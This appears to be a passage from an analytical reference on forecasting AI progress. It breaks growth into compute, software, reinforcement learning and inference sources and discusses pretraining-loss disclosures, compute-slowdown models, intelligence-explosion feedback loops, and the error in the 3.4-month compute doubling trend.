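Distillation helps explain why MIRI's catch-up rates of 16-fold to 60-fold a year are so far above Ho and colleagues' threefold. A one-time gain can produce most of that difference. If software progress is threefold a year, and small-model developers also adopt distillation over two years and cut compute by a further factor of 30, the compute needed falls 270-fold (3 × 3 × 30), or about 16-fold a year. In the third year, with distillation already in use, it falls only threefold. These numbers are hypothetical, because nobody knows how many of the models in MIRI's data learned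 from larger ones. Distillation may not be the whole explanation, since Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

The size of the saving also depends on whether the analyst counts the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT's 33-fold saving disappears if we include BERT's training compute. If ten such students shared one teacher, each would account for 13% of the teacher's compute (3% for its own training and 10% for its share of the teacher's), a 7.7-fold saving.

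Tuning a model to popular benchmarks has a similar effect. If tenfold more training compute raises a score by 10 points, and tuning adds 5 points without making the model more useful, an analyst will wrongly conclude that the newer model needs 3.2 times less compute to be equally capable. A true efficiency gain of fivefold a year would then look like 16-fold. Epoch AI makes only a small deduction for this, because models that do well on benchmarks usually do somewhat better on other tasks too.

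Reasoning models add a third distortion. A small model that reasons for a long time can match the score of a larger one that answers immediately. The small model takes less compute to train but more to produce each answer. If a study counts only training compute, this shift from training to inference looks like a saving.

Comparing models released close together can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. Epoch AI uses a much longer span, comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train and did far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That comparison implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year, and seems a better starting point for forecasting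 the frontier than any of the catch-up rates.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Much of the newer training data consists of tasks rather than text. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program can tell whether the model succeeded, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running tests on a piece of code. One common version works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, say 16.
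2. A program gives each correct attempt a score of 1 and each wrong one a score of 0.
3. The training procedure compares each score with the average. If 4 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below.
4. The procedure makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences.

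If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a type of problem once in 10,000 tries would succeed at least once in only about one in 600 groups of 16. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore wasn't practical until there were strong pretrained models. Epoch AI suggests it would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2.

The method also provides no training signal when all 16 attempts at a task succeed. Developers therefore have to keep supplying harder tasks as their models improve, so reinforcement learning requires spending on data as well as compute.

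Estimates of its contribution are rough. Epoch AI lists a gain for early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests equivalent to about 10 times more training compute. It also lists Anthropic's figure of threefold a year for all post-training improvements, but Anthropic called this an informal estimate and gave no reasoning for it.

### Growing fast from a small share

The first scale-up of reinforcement learning was partly a one-time source. It began as a small part of training compute, so developers could increase it far faster than their total compute by moving chips from pretraining. That has to end when it takes up most of the total. If reinforcement learning starts at a share s of training compute, and the two grow by factors g_RL and g_total a year, the time in years until they would be equal is:

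t = ln(1/s) / (ln g_RL − ln g_total)

With a share of 1%, growth of 1,000-fold a year and a total growing fourfold, this is 4.61 / (6.91 − 1.39), or 0.83 years. The table gives the result in months for other starting points, with the total again growing fourfold:

| Starting share | Growing 1,000x a year | Growing 100x a year | Growing 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15 | 26 | 90 |
| 1% | 10 | 17 | 60 |
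| 10% | 5 | 9 | 30 |

A starting share ten times smaller adds only five months at the fastest growth rate. The formula gives an upper limit on how long the growth can last, because developers will keep some compute for pretraining. In the 1% example, reinforcement learning reaches half of total compute after 8.5 months.

After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute. If a model's score rises with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, a drop from 1,000-fold to fourfold growth per year cuts the yearly gain from this source by 80%.

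Epoch AI warned in 2025 that progress in reasoning models might slow down. Compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every few months, and Epoch AI thought it could catch up with the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it would grow only as fast as training compute as a whole.

Capabilities did not slow on that schedule. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, which is a rise of 13 to 14 points a year. The interval for Fable 5's score runs from 159 to 166, which is consistent with a mild slowdown or speed-up but not with a return to 6 points a year.

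In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast. One would expect a new method to produce a jump, but the steeper slope needs another explanation. It may come from rapid growth in reinforcement learning compute, in which case the slope should eventually flatten. The timing doesn't settle whether this explanation is right, because Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

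The warning may have been right about reinforcement learning but wrong about overall progress. Outsiders can't check whether it was right about reinforcement learning, because developers don't publish how they divide their training compute. As for overall progress, two companies have now released figures suggesting that pretraining improved faster just as the gains from the first scale-up should have been fading.

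### Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's main models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI calls it log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* is another name for the loss.

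GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, which began to produce major results in mathematics, had a loss of about 0.76. The typical probability of the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Most of that fall is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

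Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. That is probably true of OpenAI's best scores. But a flat loss doesn't rule out software progress in pretraining, since a later model may have reached the same loss with much less compute. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead of date, which would settle the question.

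Anthropic answered on 4 December with its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. The post sets OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
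|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. About 70% of the gain came with o1, the first reasoning model, which fits a one-time jump followed by further growth. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

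Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough estimate of how much pretraining would have had to improve to produce the same gain. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score 10 points higher. At that rate, a 22-point gain would need a loss about 0.06 lower, which would have taken OpenAI nearly three years at its pace before 2026, whereas it released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. This estimate indicates only the order of magnitude, because it relies on a single pair of models that also differed in post-training.

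In a larger comparison, pretraining accounts for about half of the progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models and fitted the reasoning models' capability scores to the loss and the release date. With the loss held constant, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of that pace (95% interval: 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. This share includes reinforcement learning, better post-training data and longer reasoning. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to closed models. It might also fail to hold if pretraining stopped improving and developers moved all their effort elsewhere.

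The sudden change in OpenAI's curve could partly reflect how the company measured it. OpenAI used its own code as the test text, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, has objected that recent models train on more code than older ones. Ivanov got similar results with code, web text and a miscellaneous mix. This weakens the objection for open-weight models, but the results don't cover OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o splitting text into tokens differently from GPT-4. That could distort the flat part of the curve, but it can't explain a steep fall that began almost two years later.

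Anthropic's loss fell too. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, reports a large drop in loss for an unreleased model from November 2026 and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2's. Each company uses its own code as the test text, so only the trends are comparable.

None of these figures can yet be converted into a compute-equivalent gain, because nobody knows the floor that the loss is approaching. If avoidable loss falls with compute as in the scaling law at the start of this reference, a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is worth about 5 times more compute if the floor is 0.3, and about 40 times more if it is 0.6. That scaling law was fitted to different text, so even this range is only an illustration.

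Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, according to 机器之心. That is at most about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, from early 2023. At the usual growth rate of about fourfold a year, compute for the largest training runs would have grown more than 60-fold in three years. The difference suggests that better algorithms, data and post-training, rather than more compute, account for most of the improvement in those models, though his figure leaves out experiments and any larger models that served as teachers.

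### Longer reasoning costs compute on every query

The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 combines the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. OpenAI paid once for the reinforcement learning, which changed the model's parameters. The trained model also writes many more tokens before it answers, which adds to the cost of every answer.

If longer reasoning adds one cent to the cost of a query, ten billion queries cost an extra $100 million, and the next ten billion cost another $100 million. A $100 million training run that produced the same improvement would add nothing to the cost of later queries, as long as the model stayed the same size.

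An analyst can separate the two gains by testing a model before and after reinforcement learning, with both a small and a large allowance of tokens. The results might look like this:

| Hypothetical model | Score with 500 tokens | Score with 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 35% |
| After reinforcement learning | 42% | 70% |

Training alone adds 12 points and longer reasoning alone adds 5, but together they add 40. The model gains the other 23 points only because reinforcement learning taught it to use a long answer well. Someone who saw only the starting 30% and the final 70% in a benchmark table could credit training with the whole gain, although a customer limited to 500 tokens per query would get 42%.

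Charts of these gains are easy to misread. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses the charts OpenAI published with o1, which plot accuracy on a mathematics competition against the compute used to train and run the model. The compute axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds 15 points, a 15-point gain makes a query 10 times as expensive and a 30-point gain makes it 100 times as expensive.

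Longer reasoning is input-dependent, but developers can turn part of it into a lasting gain. They can let a model reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to reach them with fewer tokens. Distilling the model into a smaller one also reduces the compute needed per token. Anyone who lists longer reasoning as a separate source of progress should count the converted part under training instead, to avoid counting the same improvement twice.

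Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The other factor of about 1.8 came from getting more agent work out of each unit of compute. On a log scale, adding compute accounted for 63% of the increase, so most of the growth depends on continued spending.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was rising much faster than supply. If the number of queries triples each year and capacity grows 4.6-fold, compute per query can grow only about 1.5-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take more than five years. Developers can still reserve very long reasoning for the most valuable tasks, so the best benchmark scores can rise faster than the quality of the average answer.

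## How the split changes a forecast and its uncertainty

An analyst who has a growth rate and a limit for each source can project each one separately instead of extrapolating the overall trend. The forecast is the sum of these projections.

### From one trend to a sum of sources

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the base-ten logarithm of each source's yearly factor and add them up. The sum is the yearly growth in effective compute, in orders of magnitude.
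2. Give each source an end date, a remaining headroom or a rate of decline.
3. Link sources that depend on the same input, so that they slow down together.
4. Add up the gains year by year until they reach the milestone.
5. Convert effective compute to the yardstick of interest.

Suppose the milestone needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute, a millionfold increase. The past yearly factors are 1.69 for the number of chips, 1.53 for the length of runs, 1.41 for speed per chip and 3 for software. Together they add about 1.04 orders of magnitude a year. The table shows four cases, which are illustrations and not predictions:

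| Case | Chips | Run length | Chip speed | Software | Total per year | Years to gain six orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources continue | 0.228 | 0.185 | 0.149 | 0.477 | 1.039 | 5.8 |
| Runs stop lengthening | 0.228 | 0 | 0.149 | 0.477 | 0.854 | 7.0 |
| Runs stop lengthening, chip numbers grow only 1.2x a year, software's log rate halves | 0.079 | 0 | 0.149 | 0.239 | 0.467 | 12.8 |
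| All continue and software's log rate doubles | 0.228 | 0.185 | 0.149 | 0.954 | 1.516 | 4.0 |

Halving software's log rate means slowing from 3x to 1.7x a year, and doubling it means speeding up to 9x.

In the second case, run length stops growing immediately, although runs could probably still get somewhat longer. Using the central estimate of 1.15x brings the date forward by less than a month, so the exact end date hardly matters for a source this close to its limit.

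A gradual decline in a large source matters much more. If software's log rate halves every four years, software can add at most 2.75 orders of magnitude in total. With runs no longer lengthening, this decline increases the time to the milestone from 7.0 to 9.9 years.

Whether one source of progress depends on another matters about as much. If training runs stop lengthening and the number of chips grows 1.2x a year, but software keeps improving 3x a year, the milestone takes 8.5 years. If software's log rate of improvement is instead proportional to the growth in computing power available for research (the number of chips times their speed), software improvement slows to 1.9x a year and the milestone takes 11.6 years. Run length doesn't affect software progress here, because a longer run occupies the same chips for more months and adds no computing power.

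Even a fully proportional link gives a shorter wait than the 12.8 years in the table, so an analyst who chooses the 12.8-year case needs another reason for software to slow, such as data filtering reaching its ceiling. The link may also apply beyond pretraining. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works better at larger scale, but nobody has measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes with scale.

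The last step is to convert the four cases into points on Epoch AI's capability index. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the index rises 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. If software counts the same as compute, the four cases give about 16, 13, 7 and 23 points a year. The first is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since the first reasoning models.

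Effective compute is harder to convert into time horizon. If time horizon grows as effective compute to the power 0.62, the rough estimate from Epoch AI's index, six orders of magnitude more effective compute make it about 5,200 times longer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates an exponent of about 0.45, which makes it only about 530 times longer. A one-hour time horizon would grow to about two and a half working years under the first estimate and about three working months under the second.

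### Why the range has a long late tail

The time to a milestone is the distance divided by the growth rate, so a drop in the rate delays the milestone by more than an equal rise brings it forward. Compared with growth of 1.04 orders of magnitude a year, growth that is 0.5 faster brings the milestone 1.9 years earlier, while growth that is 0.5 slower delays it by 5.4 years.

A mixture of cases has the same shape. If each case in the table has a 25% chance, the median is 6.4 years and the mean is 7.4. The fast case is 2.4 years before the median, while the slow case is more than six years after it. An analyst who averages the four growth rates gets a single answer of 6.2 years, which leaves out the slow tail.

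Published forecasts can have much longer tails. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Project's model for forecasting when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, put the 10th percentile for automating coding at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. His 10th percentile is five years before the median, while his 90th is more than fifty years after it. The model's own 90th percentile was 2062, which Lifland moved to 2085.

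A slowdown also delays distant milestones more than near ones. Suppose all sources continue for two years and growth then falls to the rate in the slow case:

| Distance (orders of magnitude) | Years if the trend continues | Years with the slowdown | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 10.4 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 7.7 | 14.7 | 7.0 |

Two forecasters can therefore agree about next year and still disagree by most of a decade about a harder milestone.

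### Why linked sources widen the range

If chip growth and software progress each have a 30% chance of slowing, and the two are independent, there is a 9% chance that both will slow. If they always slow together, the chance is 30%, and a forecast that treats them as independent makes both slowing look less than a third as likely as it is.

The same thing happens with continuous ranges. Suppose that the log rate of training compute has a standard deviation of 0.15 and that of software 0.20. The variance of their sum is 0.15² + 0.20² + 2 × correlation × 0.15 × 0.20. The table gives the time to gain six orders of magnitude at two standard deviations above and below the average rate:

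| Correlation | Standard deviation of the total rate | Early end (years) | Late end (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 3.6 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 17.7 |

Going from no correlation to full correlation moves the early end by less than half a year and the late end by more than six years.

The sources of progress are likely to be positively correlated, because chips serve both training and experiments, and investors fund chips, staff and data together. Cunningham and colleagues add that more capable models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. But some sources are negatively correlated. A developer that stops lengthening its training runs can spend the money on more chips, and faster algorithmic progress shortens the optimal run. Treating negatively correlated sources as independent makes the forecast range too wide.

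The AI Futures model assumes that AI systems that improve quickly at coding also tend to improve quickly at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. By contrast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, draws most of its parameters independently. It also uses the same compute and staff growth paths in every simulation, so the forecast's range doesn't include the chance that chip growth slows sooner than expected.

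### What past data can't settle

All four cases in the worked example have exactly the same past, so fitting the record more closely can't help choose between them. The record also doesn't show whether one source depends on another. As long as compute grows steadily, software that improves threefold a year by itself looks the same as software whose progress depends on compute growth. The two accounts give different forecasts only when compute growth changes, and in the example they then differ by about three years (8.5 versus 11.6).

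*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out a bias in estimates of how much progress research effort produces. These estimates come from a period when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress that researchers credit to effort may have come from compute. If so, the same effort would achieve less once compute growth slowed.

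The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also helped build the AI Futures model, found that switching from a trend in which each doubling of the time horizon gets easier to a plain exponential moved the forecast date for automating coding from 2029 to 2034. Testing a model on older data doesn't help much if the model's main mechanism is new. Kwa thinks such a test of the METR model is probably not feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

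New experiments could separate the sources. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be opinions, but they would cover the case missing from the historical record, where one input changes and the other doesn't.

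### If time horizon follows compute

Whitfill and colleagues make the link between compute and software explicit. Their two-part model is based on the observation that the time horizon and R&D compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025.

In the first part, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A. If 1% more effective compute makes the horizon γ% longer, the growth rates (g) satisfy:

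g_Y = γ × (g_A + g_C)

The second part is the equation that Jones used for the growth of ideas, with experimental compute E as the only research input:

yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much more progress extra experiments bring. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, so λ × g_E = β × g_A, which gives:

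g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

If training and experiments each take a fixed share of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate g as the total. Substituting into the first equation gives the main result:

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Since g_Y and g were both constant in the past, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite a figure of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, ten times more R&D compute makes the time horizon 7.7 times longer. Larger training runs contribute a factor of 2.8 and better algorithms a factor of 2.7.

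The derivation ignores the time algorithmic progress takes to adjust. If β is 1 and progress is slowing from threefold a year to half that log rate, the remaining gap to the new rate halves roughly every 15 months. The model therefore somewhat overestimates the delay soon after a slowdown begins.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute for models built with the same algorithms should give a straight line on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. They used 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. Most of the horizons were estimates from benchmark scores, and the direct measurements for Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones.

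A single slope for both families explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark. The largest models fell below the line, possibly because Meta trained its larger models on the same amount of text as its smaller ones. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 94.9%.

The result supports only the first part of the model, that more training compute lengthens the time horizon at a steady rate when algorithms don't change. It does not test whether algorithmic progress slows when growth in experimental compute does. The paper acknowledges that other models with a constant γ would pass the same check. Halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by 50% if the untested part holds, but by only about 26% if algorithms kept improving at their old pace.

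### Month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029

Whitfill and colleagues forecast time-horizon growth by multiplying future compute growth by the past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth. To estimate future compute, they use OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assume that FLOP per dollar keeps improving as before. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

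In this projection, AI systems complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is about two years for week-long tasks at 50% reliability and seven years for month-long tasks at 80%. The 80% time horizon is always shorter than the 50% one, so systems reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability later, and more of the progress needed comes during the slow period.

If γ declines as compute grows, the delays are longer. A version of the model that allows for this decline fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better and predicts a delay of seven years for week-long tasks, instead of two. But a more flexible curve always fits at least as well, and two model families are too few to establish a decline.

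The projected dates are outdated because the projection assumes a time horizon that doubles every seven months, while Chan and colleagues estimate that the doubling time since 2024 is about three months. The delays also depend on OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, and would shrink if the slowdown in compute came later.

### Is research labor the bottleneck?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute and not on the supply of researchers, human or AI. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and so improve their successors faster. They acknowledge this, and describe their model as accurate only if compute is the bottleneck, or otherwise only until such a loop takes off.

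In a version of the model that also includes human labor, a 1% increase in labor counts for about twice as much as a 1% increase in experimental compute, but OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%.

That result depends on labor continuing to grow slowly. Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, while AI systems raise the growth of research labor from 1.6-fold to tenfold. The same formula then gives time-horizon growth about 12% faster than before. Whether the compute slowdown matters depends on if AI labor can replace human researchers, and if either can make up for scarce compute.

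Economists address the second question with the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. If it is above one, a developer can largely replace compute with labor. If it is well below one, extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do because they are waiting for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu estimated that labor could replace compute in their baseline model, but not in a model where only experiments near the scale of the largest training runs matter.

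Chan and colleagues consider it an open question which description is right. The answer depends on how well small experiments predict what works at the frontier, which Josephson and Davidson disagree about. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the estimates inconclusive.

In a 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham cite the compute-slowdown model as a reason progress might decelerate, but write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

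### How a feedback loop changes the growth rate

In models with a feedback loop, better software increases the research effort that produces the next improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways this can happen. More capable systems can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient ones can do more research per unit of compute on tasks they can already do. Both require compute to run the AI systems, so research now uses chips for running AI researchers as well as for training and experiments.

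If a 1% improvement in software increases research effort enough to produce a further ℓ% improvement, then ℓ measures the strength of the loop. The further improvement produces another, and so on, for a total of 1 + ℓ + ℓ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − ℓ) when ℓ is below 1. In the long run the loop multiplies software's log growth rate by this amount, so the rate doubles if ℓ is 0.5 and rises fivefold if ℓ is 0.8. If ℓ is above 1, progress speeds up even when compute and human staff stop growing.

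A loop that can't sustain itself can therefore still bring a date forward by years. A strength of 0.5 produces the 4.0-year case in the worked example. Such a loop can also offset much of a slowdown in compute. With slower chip growth and fully linked software, the milestone takes 11.6 years, or 7.4 if the loop doubles software's log rate.

Cunningham and colleagues treat the strength of the feedback loop as the product of three factors: how much software improves per unit of research effort, how much effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with better software. With their central values, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the capability index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since the first coding agents, and the figure appears to be rising. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a strength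 of about 0.6, enough to multiply software's log growth rate by about 2.5 in the long run. Recent growth rates may already include part of that effect, so applying the whole multiplier to them could count that part twice.

The 15% threshold depends on how much of past progress came from software. This figure is based on software improving threefold a year while research effort also grew threefold. If software improved tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses, and effort grew as before, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the current 9%. But if part of the tenfold gain came from growing compute, that part would not continue in a loop that runs on software alone.

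### From acceleration to explosion, and what limits it

Once AI does all the research, the loop can be very strong. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows how the Jones equation then changes. If research labor is compute multiplied by software efficiency (A), and compute is fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ now measures the returns to labor. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and fades if it is smaller.

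In an illustrative calculation, Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of earlier estimates for three fields of AI research. Each doubling of software quality then raises the pace of progress by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. If it starts at 7.6 months, which matches the worked example's threefold growth a year, reaching that pace would take about 29 months.

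These numbers are very uncertain. In two of the three fields, the 90% interval for λ/β includes values below 1, which would mean that progress fades. Past compute growth also biases the central estimates upward, although leaving out improvements made after pretraining may bias them downward.

Ord questions whether such growth could approach infinity at a fixed date, as the equation implies. Each improvement takes a full cycle, from research to a new AI system that does better research. If a cycle always takes three months, there are only four a year, however large each improvement is. Approaching infinity at a fixed date requires the cycle time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Longer training runs could therefore slow the cycle even as they raise compute. Chan and colleagues note that developers might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining.

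A loop can also run out of things to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary growth spurts, because AI will help more with some parts of AI development than with others. Some parts, such as kernels, have limited room for improvement. Others make up only part of the cost. If two necessary processes each account for half the compute cost and AI improves only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half.

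Some of the growth in the supply of AI labor is also one-time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so it cannot grow that much again in a later six months.

### The same inputs in different models

Models in which AI speeds up AI research often include a slowdown in compute growth and still produce early dates. In Kwa's model for METR, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and its growth then gradually falls from twofold to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Human staff double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year. Even so, in the median simulation AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032.

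One reason is that people concentrate on the tasks AI can't do. If AI handles a fraction f of tasks, the human labor on each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. Software progress in the model is proportional to:

(human labor / (1 − f))^α × compute^ζ × software^(1−β)

The exponent α is small, though. At 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, a 100-fold increase in labor per task raises research output only 2.5-fold. Growing compute accounts for much of the remaining increase, so the early date does not come from the loop alone. The model also starts with software progress at a fast rate of fivefold a year.

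Kwa's model relates the worked example to levels of automation. With the other inputs at the middle of Kwa's ranges, going from about 38% to 99% automation takes 6.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute. At the starting growth rates, that increase would take 5.7 years, close to the 5.8 years in the example's first case.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the pace of progress as research productivity multiplied by the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute doubles the pace. If compute stopped growing in this model, progress would continue and even speed up, because research productivity rises tenfold between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses top experts in every field. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the same halt in compute growth would eventually bring algorithmic progress close to zero, because ideas keep getting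 harder to find.

The AI Futures model includes both slower input growth, which bends the trend down, and automation, which bends it up. A December 2025 update put the date for automating coding about five years later than the group's previous model did. Smaller effects from early automation accounted for about two of those years, slower growth in compute and staff for one, and counting experimental compute as a research input for another. Most of the rest came from new parameter estimates.

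A feedback loop has less time to affect a forecast when the milestone is close. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when AI will be able to replace all human researchers at an AI company. Extending the recent pace of progress without any further speed-up gives July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty. The full model, restricted to simulations in which AI had already made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. Part of that five-to-seven-month gap comes from a higher estimate of current AI research skill.

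## Checking the split against past forecasts and the speed-up since late 2025

An analyst who divides progress among its sources can still project continued growth from a source that is about to slow down, or predict a slowdown that doesn't arrive. AI forecasters have made both mistakes. The speed-up since late 2025 is harder to assess because analysts disagree about which source caused it.

### The 3.4-month doubling

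In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found that training compute had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. Extending that trend to 2026 would have given a further 300-million-fold increase. At the 4.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2018, the increase would be about 100,000-fold, so the prediction would have been about 3,000 times too high.

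The original estimate relied on about 15 models. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) used more than 120 and found a doubling time closer to six months, or fourfold growth a year. Most of this revision corrects the original estimate rather than reflecting a slowdown. The larger dataset covers the same years as well as later ones, and Epoch AI concluded that analyses based on the old figure had been biased by about a factor of two.

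Growth also slowed. In Epoch AI's later figures for the largest models, compute grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and 2024 but only 4.2-fold a year after 2018, which implies about 6.3-fold a year before 2018. On these figures, the drop from 11.5 to 6.3 is a correction to the old estimate, and the drop from 6.3 to 4.2 is a real slowdown. The correction accounts for about 60% of the total drop on a log scale, but this split is rough because the estimates come from different selections of models.

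A one-time jump may explain why the 2018 line was so steep. Around 2015 and 2016, large companies began training some models with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same year. Compute within this group then doubled only about every ten months. A line that starts with an ordinary model and ends with one of these larger models treats the jump as part of the trend.

The numbers fit this explanation. A 300,000-fold increase takes 62 months at the 2018 pace. Doubling every six months for that long gives about 1,300-fold growth, which leaves a factor of about 240 for the jump. If so, 43% of the growth, measured on a log scale, was one-time. Epoch AI calls its division into eras speculative, although the trend for large models changed little when Epoch varied the threshold for including them.

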